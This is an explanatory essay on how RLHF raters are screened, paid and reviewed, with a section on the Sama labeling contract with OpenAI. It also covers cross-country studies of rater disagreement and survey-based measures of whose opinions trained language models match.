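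### Tests, reviewers and pay

Entry tests at OpenAI and Meta favored candidates who agreed with company staff. Projects can keep checking for agreement after hiring by mixing in test questions with fixed answers, often called gold questions. Raters who miss too many lose access to the work. This removes people who click at random, but if the questions concern matters of opinion, it also removes people who disagree with the fixed answers.

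A hypothetical example shows how quickly test questions can change a pool of raters. Suppose half the raters belong to group A, whose members agree with the answer key 90% of the time, and half to group B, whose members agree 70% of the time. Raters must get at least eight of ten test questions right to stay in the pool. About 93% of group A pass but only 38% of group B, so group A's share of the pool rises from 50% to 71%. After a second such test, it reaches 86%. If A and B are nationalities, the vendor has changed the national makeup of its workforce without asking raters their nationality.

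Some vendors check raters' answers against each other instead of against an answer key. Removing raters who often disagree with their colleagues then disadvantages whichever group is in the minority on that project. The same Filipino rater might keep access on a mostly Filipino team but lose it on a mostly American one.

A reviewer can also change or reject a rating, in which case the stored record holds the reviewer's judgment even though the vendor's payroll shows that somebody else did the task. If the raters work in Nairobi and the reviewers in California, data counted as Kenyan may reflect American judgments wherever the two groups disagreed. Researchers can also influence ratings informally. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but Coyne points out that it also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which mixed the researchers' views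 into the workers' judgments.

Payment per task gives raters a financial reason to predict the reviewer's view. Suppose a rating earns 50 cents if the reviewer accepts it and nothing otherwise. A rater who expects an honest answer to pass 60% of the time and a guess at the reviewer's view to pass 90% of the time can expect to earn an average of 30 cents for honesty and 45 cents for guessing. Time limits make this worse, because careful disagreement takes longer than a familiar verdict. Bloomberg reported in 2023, as quoted by OSNews, that Google's contract raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer under convoluted instructions. The raters had no special expertise in the subjects, which ranged from drug doses to state laws.

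The threat of losing an account may have a similar effect. According to the encyclopedia entry *Surge AI*, workers on DataAnnotation have complained of unexplained account cancellations. A class action filed in May 2025 accused Surge of deliberately misclassifying its workers as independent contractors and withholding wages. A rater who doesn't know which judgments led to a ban has good reason to avoid unusual ones. High inter-rater agreement could therefore come from shared caution instead of shared opinions, though nobody has measured how often raters avoid unusual judgments for this reason.

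### Sama's contract with OpenAI

The best-documented case of harm to workers concerns safety labels. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to have workers in Nairobi label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo revealed the details in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), using company documents and interviews with four workers. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI used their labels to train a toxic-text detector, which it built into ChatGPT.

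So the workers classified passages rather than choosing the better of two answers. Later summaries often omit this distinction. Bloomberg's, which FlowingData quoted, describes laborers in Kenya working "to make ChatGPT less toxic", a phrase that would fit RLHF equally well. The distinction matters for model values because a labeler who marks many borderline passages as hate speech can make a filter more sensitive, but has no say in whether the chatbot sounds deferential or blunt, or in how it advises a user about a quarrel with a parent.

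OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labelers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 after tax and said its fee also covered overheads. Workers told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. That is two to four minutes per passage by the workers' figures and nearly eight by Sama's. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most adults need around four minutes to read 1,000 words. At the fastest pace, a labeler could not have read many long passages in full.

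All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. They said counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that individual and group sessions were available. In February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sama began a separate pilot for the company, collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under US law. Within weeks Sama ended all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule. OpenAI attributed the illegal images to a miscommunication. Most of the labelers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs.

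The people who rated InstructGPT's outputs gave a very different account at about the same time. In an optional survey, most of the 19 who responded said they enjoyed the task and thought the pay was fair. Raters with complaints may have been less willing to answer a survey from their client, but the contrast is still a reason not to assume that preference raters worked under the same conditions as the workers in Nairobi.

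Workers have since started to publish their own accounts. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which Miceli helps to lead, pays data workers to research and describe their workplaces. Michael Geoffrey Asia, the secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, wrote for it in 2025 about a job holding intimate chats with strangers under invented identities. Asia came to suspect that the job was to stand in for an AI companion or to produce conversations that would train one. If the chats did become training data, they were closer to demonstrations than to comparisons, and Asia could not have aimed at the developer's standard because nobody had explained what the work was for.

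The association's survey with WageIndicator was anonymous, so nobody can match respondents' answers about exhaustion to the labels they produced. Testimony about working conditions can establish that people suffered, but it seldom includes the data that would show whether their judgments also changed.

### Could strain change the ratings?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out how it might. By a rater's state they mean current mood, attention and self-control, as opposed to lasting traits such as nationality. Suppose that unstrained raters prefer output X to output Y with probability p₀, that strain changes this probability by δ, and that a fraction f of all ratings come from strained raters. The overall probability is then

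p = p₀ + fδ

If p₀ is 50%, δ is 15 percentage points and f is 20%, X wins 53% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that win rate into a reward difference of 0.12 in favor of X. If the reference model produces X and Y equally often, the trained model produces X 53% of the time when the penalty weight β is 1, and about 77% of the time when β is 0.1.

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much independent information as 48 raters. High agreement wouldn't rule out the shift, because raters in the same group might all be leaning the same way.

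Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk guess that raters under sustained strain may come to favor answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice, a pattern they call "survival level emotional authenticity". They predict that it will be strongest in answers about grief, abuse or loneliness and weak in answers to factual questions. Training simply for a warm tone would produce a more even increase across topics. They also predict that a rater's preference for such answers will grow with exposure to disturbing content. Only someone with a vendor's or developer's records could test this.

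All of this is a hypothesis, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyzed no ratings and describe the numbers in their model as illustrative. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. Strain could affect preference data if the same people moved between the two kinds of work, or if the prompts they compared were themselves distressing, but nobody has shown how often either happens. The proposed pilot would examine three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model for which GPT-4o judged the new comparisons. The pilot could show whether the measurements work, but not that tired or frightened people caused the pattern.

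The hypothesis complicates any comparison between countries. A vendor that does most of its work in one city puts many raters under the same managers, targets and schedule. If their ratings differ from ratings made elsewhere, the cause might be the workplace rather than the culture. Better working conditions would remove a difference caused by the workplace but not one caused by values.

### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

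A comfortable, well-paid rater may still have no real view about an item. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF often wrongly treats answers given without a real view as preferences. They build on survey research dating from the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that varied almost at random. Other research shows that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

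Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They found pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% of pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, the rate was 20% in the main analysis but 55% in an appendix check covering far more pairs, so the true rate is unclear.

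One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent PRISM cases with exactly repeated text. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of them and had constructed one on the spot in 32%. These percentages describe only cases selected for inconsistency, and classifying them required interpretation.

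In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed whether the majority classified a prompt as harmful in 18.6% of cases. A vendor that removed inconsistent raters as routine quality control could therefore make a safety classifier stricter without anyone choosing a stricter policy.

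That percentage may combine two results from the simulation in the appendix, which repeatedly drew panels of five raters. Panels of consistent raters reached a different majority from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. Together, these make up 18.7% of the prompts. If the published figure does combine them, filtering out the inconsistent raters alone changed the majority on about 11% of prompts.

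The consistency measure is also open to question. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary overall. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A rater who distinguishes carefully between a worried parent's question and a request for instructions will have widely spread scores and may look inconsistent, so the filter might remove some of the most discerning raters.

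Race, gender, age, education, income and politics explained little or none of the variation in consistency. The published model for PluriHarms did not include country, so it can't show whether raters' reliability differs by country. But it suggests that vendors can't find consistent raters by recruiting from a particular demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether filtering or reweighting would improve a reward model. They estimate that showing raters 5% of items twice as a basic check would add about 5% to a project's cost.

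Repeating items would not reveal every problem. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If the interpretations differ by country, the data will seem to show that people in two countries want different things from a chatbot, when the raters actually understood "helpful" differently. Detecting this requires interviews, or statistical tests of whether an item works the same way in both groups.

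### What a rater is supposed to contribute

How much a rater's country should matter depends on whether the developer wants the rater to extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence or exercise authority, which are Coyne's three roles.

When raters extend the designers' judgment, it makes sense to test them on questions with fixed answers and overrule them when they get one wrong. Coyne's main example of this approach is InstructGPT, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On this view, a rater's country should make no difference, since good raters in Dhaka and Denver will both reproduce what the researchers think. But designers may find it easier to train people who resemble them, and Coyne expects this approach to favor such people.

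When raters supply evidence, their country matters only for some questions. Whether a drug dose is correct doesn't depend on the country, so the developer needs raters who know medicine. To learn whether a joke is offensive in Kenya, the developer needs Kenyans or people who know them well, and disagreement among these raters is part of the finding. Coyne argues that a developer who wants to learn what a community thinks should record the share of raters who gave each answer and avoid fixed answer keys and agreement scores.

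Raters with authority have a say because of whom they represent, so their country matters in itself. The developer treats their decision as binding even if it disagrees. Coyne recommends this approach for political disputes, such as whether a chatbot should take a side on a contested election or decline to answer. A developer cannot combine it with screening raters for agreement with the designers, because that screening removes the independence that gives the raters their authority.

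Real projects mix these roles. Most of OpenAI's screening suited raters who extend the company's judgment, but the question about cultural groups makes sense only if the company wanted knowledge that its staff lacked. Vague instructions cause a related problem. If a company asks raters to make sure that an output is "harmless" without defining the word, one may try to guess company policy, another may consult local opinion and a third may follow conscience. The model then gets some unknown mixture of these answers rather than the values of the raters' country.

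There is a good case for strict instructions, because they let a developer give users in every country the same answer to the same question and change its policy without hiring new people. They also make it clear who is responsible, since a company that wrote an 83-page rulebook can hardly blame a contractor paid a few dollars an hour for what its chatbot does. Coyne warns that a company might instead advertise its raters' independence while keeping control of the result, and so appear to hand them responsibility that it still holds.

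The argument against strict instructions is that they leave decisions about a product used worldwide to a few people at one company, and every rater then has to repeat those people's mistakes. For example, Meta's internal standards, which Reuters obtained in August 2025, defined acceptable chatbot behavior for staff and contractors in more than 200 pages. Willison (2025) noted in a blog post on the leak that they allowed "sensual" chats with children and false medical information. Many raters in any country would have objected to the sensual chats, but marking one as unacceptable would have been an error under the rules.

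Governments can also write rules for this work. CNCERT/CC's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a draft Chinese standard for generative AI, sets safety requirements for annotation rules, annotators and checks on the results. A state with that power over developers can influence the labels directly, regardless of what its citizens think or where the raters live. Most host countries have no such power over a company in California.

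Hosting the raters also does not give a country authority in Coyne's sense. That would require a random or otherwise representative sample of people and a developer that had agreed to accept their verdict. Vendors in Nairobi and Manila hire whoever applies, passes the client's tests and accepts the pay. These workers might provide good evidence of local opinion on some questions, but they have no claim to speak for Kenya or the Philippines.

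## Experiments that compare raters from different countries

A country's values can enter preference data only if its raters judge the same outputs differently from raters elsewhere. Several research teams have tested this by giving similar or identical material to people in different countries, and they found differences, some of them large. But people within one country also disagree a great deal, and in the studies that allow a comparison, nationality explains only a small part of the overall disagreement.

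### Unsafe conversations and offensive comments

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a good design for comparing two countries. Raters in India (93) and the United States (80) each judged part of a set of 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They used 24 safety criteria covering harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. Each conversation got 60 to 70 ratings, whereas most projects collect three to five.

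The extra ratings matter because small groups differ by chance. If 65 ratings of one conversation are split about evenly between two countries, the countries have to differ by about 24 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With only three raters from each country, chance would remain a plausible explanation even if all the raters from one country disagreed with all the raters from the other.

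However, the DICES paper does not report the size of the difference between Indian and American raters. Its analysis covers a second set of data, in which 104 people in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The majority's judgment differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all the conversations, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. A developer could therefore change many safety labels by replacing lay raters with experts, without moving any work abroad.

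*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered many more countries but used social media comments instead of chatbot outputs. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own. The researchers chose half of the 4,554 comments because they expected people to disagree about them, and the rest because the comments expressed moral sentiments or mentioned particular social groups. At least three people from each region rated each comment.

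*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), an earlier analysis of the same survey, reports averages for some countries on a scale that starts at zero. Participants in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged more than 1.2, while those in China averaged less than 0.6. Regional differences persisted when the researchers used regression to account for age, gender or socioeconomic status, with F statistics between 26.8 and 32.5 on 7 and 7,515 degrees of freedom. Such values are very unlikely to arise by chance, but even a small effect can be statistically clear in a large sample. In an ordinary regression, they would mean that region explained between 2% and 3% of the variation left after each control. Country might explain somewhat more, since a regional average can hide differences between neighboring countries.

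Davani and colleagues also measured raters' agreement with people from their own region and from elsewhere, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and agreement with outsiders from 0.09 to 0.11. The ratio of the first to the second was highest in Sub-Saharan Africa, at 1.36, and North America, at 1.31. In the region that includes China, it was 1.00, so people there agreed with each other no more than with outsiders. Including so many contested comments probably lowered all of these figures. Even so, two random North Americans would often have disagreed about the same comment.

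### One comment, eight regions

Davani and colleagues list three of the comments that divided the regions most. One blames feminism for the presence of transgender athletes and students. Another asks whether growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. The last calls a man a child predator and dares Trump supporters to defend him. The table shows whether each region's raters judged each comment offensive.

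| Region | Feminism comment | God's law comment | Predator comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arab countries | Yes | Yes | No |
| North America | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oceania | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indian cultural sphere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | No | No | Yes |
| Sinosphere, including China | No | No | No |
| Western Europe | No | No | No |

A vendor that hired only in North America would record the feminism comment as offensive, while one that hired only in India would record it as inoffensive. A vendor that hired in both regions and gave each one vote would get a tie.

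Pooling all the individual ratings would not settle the matter either. Suppose that each region had the minimum of three raters, for a total of 24. In each of the four regions that found the comment offensive, two or three raters must have said so. In each of the other four, one or none did. Between 8 and 16 of the 24 raters therefore called the comment offensive, so the majority label could go either way. With either label, the stored record would not show that the regions had disagreed.

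This example shows how a label could depend on where raters live, but it isn't good evidence that Indians and North Americans differ over this comment. If every rater had an even chance of calling it offensive, the eight regions' verdicts would still split evenly 27% of the time. Among thousands of contested comments, many such splits would appear without any regional difference. Averages over many comments are stronger evidence.

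Raters from different regions also disagreed more about comments that mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion than about other comments. If the same holds for chatbot outputs, moving safety labeling to another country would mainly change how a filter treats these subjects and would have little effect on how it treats ordinary insults.

### Preferences among chatbot answers

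Preference raters judge more than offensiveness. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied preferences more directly in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific. Participants talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose. They first saw answers from up to four models and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no rules about what made an answer good.

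Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each one beat the others, then repeated the ranking for separate groups of participants. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 four places lower in the United States. Some of these differences may be noise. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people from the whole pool, the rankings varied considerably. The ten best models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in scores can move a model several places.

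Participants also chose their own subjects, so a model might do worse in one region simply because people there asked it harder questions. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by using equal numbers of neutral, values-related and controversial conversations. They also found that people preferred different answers even when their prompts were nearly identical, such as "Does God exist?"

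Agreement about general principles can hide such differences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a reanalysis of PRISM, reports that participants widely wanted truthfulness but disagreed about what makes something true.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, avoided the problem of subject choice by using the same pool of prompts in every country. The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region. Every participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers. One was the default answer of Meta's model Llama 3.3, and the other three differed in the values they expressed. For most prompts, those values ranged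 either from traditional to secular or from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

The researchers scored each person on these two scales by averaging their choices, then compared the distributions of scores. The distributions were very similar in all five countries, and scores varied widely within each one. This is surprising because social scientists derived the two scales from the World Values Survey, where they do separate countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the everyday prompts explain the difference. People who disagree about God or abortion may want similar advice about public speaking.

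Their appendix contains a much larger difference between countries. Participants chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. With 3,000 people per country, sampling error can't explain the 26-point gap between the United States and India. The main analysis left these choices out because the default answers usually leaned toward secular or self-expression values and would have skewed the scores. The finding that countries were similar is therefore based on only 39% of the American choices but 65% of the Indian ones.

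It isn't clear why Americans liked the default answer so much more. The model wrote all the answers in English, and professional translators put them into the other languages. About half of the Indian participants read them in Hindi. Translation might weaken the default answer more than the others, or Americans might be more used to its style. Comparing Indians who read English with Indians who read Hindi would help separate the effect of language from that of country, but the published percentage combines the two groups.

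The finding of similarity can hold even when people's survey answers reveal which country they are from. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes a dataset built from surveys of values, reports that a person's answers identify their country with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. That accuracy comes from combining many answers, and each answer may differ only modestly between countries. Suppose that people in country A say yes to any question 60% of the time, people in country B say yes 40% of the time, and the answers are independent. A researcher could then guess a person's country correctly 60% of the time from one answer and about 93% of the time from 51 answers. A developer collecting single ratings on separate items would still see a lot of overlap between the two countries.

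### Broad agreement and a near-null result

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects open to reasonable disagreement. OpenAI generated three of the answers to represent different opinions and added one from GPT-4o. It later released a related dataset, CoVal, which includes criteria that participants wrote for judging such answers. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) quotes a request from CoVal for bullet points for a talk at a mosque, praising arranged marriage over love marriage and leaving out Western criticism. A rater's religion or upbringing could plausibly have a strong effect on how they rank answers to this request.

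OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with those of a reasoning model that applied the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI did not break the results down by country and left cultural divides for future research. The average is consistent with a sizable difference between countries. If the American third of the participants agreed with the model 90% of the time and everyone else agreed 75% of the time, the overall figure would still be 80%. The model that applied the rules had also learned from earlier human preference data, so its agreement with participants may partly reflect the preferences of those earlier raters.

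Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reported results by nationality in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* and found almost no difference. They asked 550 raters to choose the better of two actions in 2,262 dilemmas, with ten raters per dilemma. In one, a manager who fears layoffs has to decide whether to admit this to an anxious team. The researchers calculated how often each group of raters chose the action that expressed a given trait.

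| Trait | United States | England | All other nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 43% |

No two groups differed by more than four points. Age made slightly more difference, with raters under 35 choosing the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54. The results are good evidence that American and English raters have similar average leanings on such questions. They provide little evidence about Kenya or the Philippines, because all other nationalities together supplied only about 7% of the ratings. The 46% figure for assertiveness in that group comes from 357 ratings, so its margin of error is about five points even if every rating is independent.

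Equal averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose every American recommends the empathetic action in one dilemma and the detached action in another, and every Kenyan does the reverse. Both groups favor empathy half the time, but they disagree about both dilemmas. A study of preference data would have to check whether the groups agree on each item, because each rater's choice trains the reward model on particular answers.

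### Separating country from everything else

Countries differ in language, age, education and religion, so any of these may cause a gap between two national samples. The regional differences in offensiveness ratings remained after controlling for age, gender and socioeconomic status, so those factors alone don't explain them. The published controls don't include religion or education. Controlling for religion could remove part of what the researcher wants to measure, since religion may be one of the main ways that growing up in a country shapes a person's judgment.

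Language is harder to rule out as an explanation. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported high proficiency in English, but many of the comments concern American politics and use American slang. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. It seems unlikely that Americans and Australians understood the English comments less well, so some participants elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion. If so, their misreadings would appear in the data as cultural differences.

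Requiring English also makes the samples less representative of their countries. Fluent English speakers in Brazil or Egypt are probably better educated and more familiar with American media than most people there, so their ratings may be closer to American ones. This would be a serious flaw in a survey of national opinion, but it matters less in a study of English preference data, because the vendors who collect that data also hire people who can read English.

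Shared moral values sometimes predicted agreement better than region did. Davani and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about values such as care, equality, loyalty and purity, and sorted them into six groups by their answers. Agreement was 0.18 in one group, higher than in any region, and 0.07 in another, lower than in any region. The groups also overlapped with geography, and the one that endorsed all the values most strongly consisted mainly of people from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. A developer that wanted raters with a particular moral outlook might do better to select them by questionnaire than by country.

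Much of the remaining variation is individual. In PRISM, even the model Americans liked best, if shown with three others, would be a typical American participant's first choice only 45% of the time. Salminen and colleagues made a similar point in the title of a 2018 paper, "Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual", which Davani and colleagues cite.

Ali and colleagues surveyed people in Germany and the United States and included country in their statistical model alongside gender, age, politics and ethnicity. In their main results, they report effects for the other four characteristics but not for country. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People who shared one of these characteristics still often disagreed: within groups, agreement on toxicity, measured by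 Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### From different ratings to different models

None of these studies compared a model trained on one country's ratings with a model trained on another's. In the closest experiment, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points. The researchers used direct preference optimization, so they did not fit separate reward models. Their results show that changing the raters can change a model's behavior, at least when all the training ratings come from one group.

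Zhang and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which all the raters held the same view. They simulated these raters with GPT-4o, instructing it always to prefer the answer that expressed a chosen value, such as traditionalism. They then trained two Llama models on its choices and checked how often the trained models' answers expressed the value more strongly than the original models' answers. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, the trained models' answers did so only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance, even with candidates from 21 different models.

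This was because the answers were too alike. On the everyday prompts, 60% to 80% of ordinary four-answer sets contained no traditional or security-minded answer. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, and the fine-tuned models' win rates rose to between 70% and 90%.

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, which limits the effect of moving the work to another country. Even if every rater in Nairobi preferred a more religious answer to a question about grief, the data could not reflect that preference if all the candidate answers were secular. The developer decides how to generate the candidates, so it can block or amplify a country's influence without replacing any raters.

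Raters also influence which finished model a developer chooses to release. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by having panels of 100 people choose among the 21 models, then checking how well each choice suited other groups. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well than the models chosen by representative panels. The simulations used the American and British samples separately, so they did not test panels from one country choosing for another.

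Raters in these experiments also worked under different conditions from commercial raters. PRISM participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes and could follow their own taste without risking a longer-term job. D3CODE removed people who failed any of five control questions, but these were about obviously inoffensive text and so tested attention more than opinion. Vendor staff work under detailed rules and can lose their income for departing from an answer key. These constraints probably make national differences smaller in commercial work than in the experiments, although a shared workplace can add differences of its own.

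D3CODE could partly test how much instructions matter, because only half its participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. If regional differences were smaller in that half, it would mean that written rules had reduced the effect of location. However, the published analyses combine the two halves.

The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues released with their survey, comes closer to commercial conditions. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The team hired these raters through a data labeling platform for $28 to $90 an hour, and the raters went through training, attention tests and checks on their written explanations. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of prompts and answers. The researchers generated most of the first-round answers so that they would express different values.

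Researchers could use this dataset to train one reward model on Indian ratings and another on American ratings, if enough raters in both countries judged the same items in English. They would also need to train two models on random halves of the American ratings. Those two would differ somewhat by chance. Only a larger difference between the Indian and American models would be evidence that the raters' country changed what the reward model learned.

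## Tests of whose opinions and language trained models favor

People in different countries sometimes judge the same answer differently, but experiments on raters don't test the finished model. Other researchers ask a trained model the questions that pollsters ask the public and check whose answers it matches. The result reflects everything that went into the model, so a match with one country's opinion doesn't show that the country's raters caused it.

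### From a survey question to a distance

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied this method to an Anthropic chatbot model. They took 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, both of which poll people in many countries. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to each answer and the share of people in each country who chose it. They scored how similar the model's probabilities were to each country's shares, then averaged the scores over all the questions.

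Their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the model's distribution of answers, Q is a country's and M is the average of the two, then

similarity = 1 − √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

Here H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when responses split evenly between two answers. Similarity ranges from 0 for distributions with no answer in common to 1 for identical distributions.

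One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it, for an average of 21.3%. If we assume for simplicity that all remaining responses favored democracy, the entropies are 0.103 for the model, 0.978 for Americans and 0.747 for the average. Subtracting half of each of the first two from the third gives 0.747 − 0.052 − 0.489 = 0.206. The square root is 0.454, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.55.

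| | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.35% | 1 |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.22 |

The United States is the closest of the three countries to the model, but the model's answer poorly reflects American opinion, because two in five Americans chose an option that the model almost never picked. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the closest country is the one where the largest share of people chose that answer. A country where 90% chose democracy would score 0.83, regardless of where it was or who had rated the model's training data.

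A model's score also depends on the distance measure. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of the order of the answers. Suppose a question offers four answers from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second scores 0.67 on the paper's scale, and one that always picks the last scores 0. The Jensen–Shannon measure would give both models 0.

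### The first results: American groups and national averages

Santurkar and colleagues compared answers from nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models with those of 60 groups of Americans, using 1,498 questions from Pew's domestic polls. Models with only pre-training were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, which had only pre-training, with its text-davinci-003, which was also tuned on human feedback.

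| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Tuning reduced the model's agreement with all four groups, but the drop was smaller for the wealthy and the liberal, so they moved up the ranking. One reason for the general drop is that text-davinci-003 typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, whereas real groups are divided. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no large group of Democrats would match.

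The groups that rose in the ranking resemble the raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and had degrees. Santurkar and colleagues noted this resemblance but warned against concluding that the method had recovered the raters' views, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or raters behind its commercial models. AI21's feedback-tuned model showed no such shift and behaved much like the untuned models. Every group in the study was American, so it could not test whether OpenAI's models had moved toward opinion in the Philippines or Bangladesh.

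The Anthropic study did compare countries, and its model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not move the answers closer to opinion in countries where people speak those languages. Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond did shift its answers toward that country's, but sometimes produced a stereotype. For example, about 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42.1% said it was acceptable. When asked how a Russian would respond, the model assigned these answers probabilities of 73.9% and 0.5%.

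Durmus and colleagues also varied how much RLHF the model received and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions it matched. If the raters' opinions had been the main influence, more RLHF should have moved the model closer to them. However, the raters were mainly North Americans, and the model was already close to American opinion, so it had less room to move in that direction.

### Before and after alignment training

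Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models at successive stages of training. They tested two openly available pre-trained models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, and four chat models that developers had built from them. For three of the four chat models, they could also test the version produced by supervised fine-tuning, before preference training.

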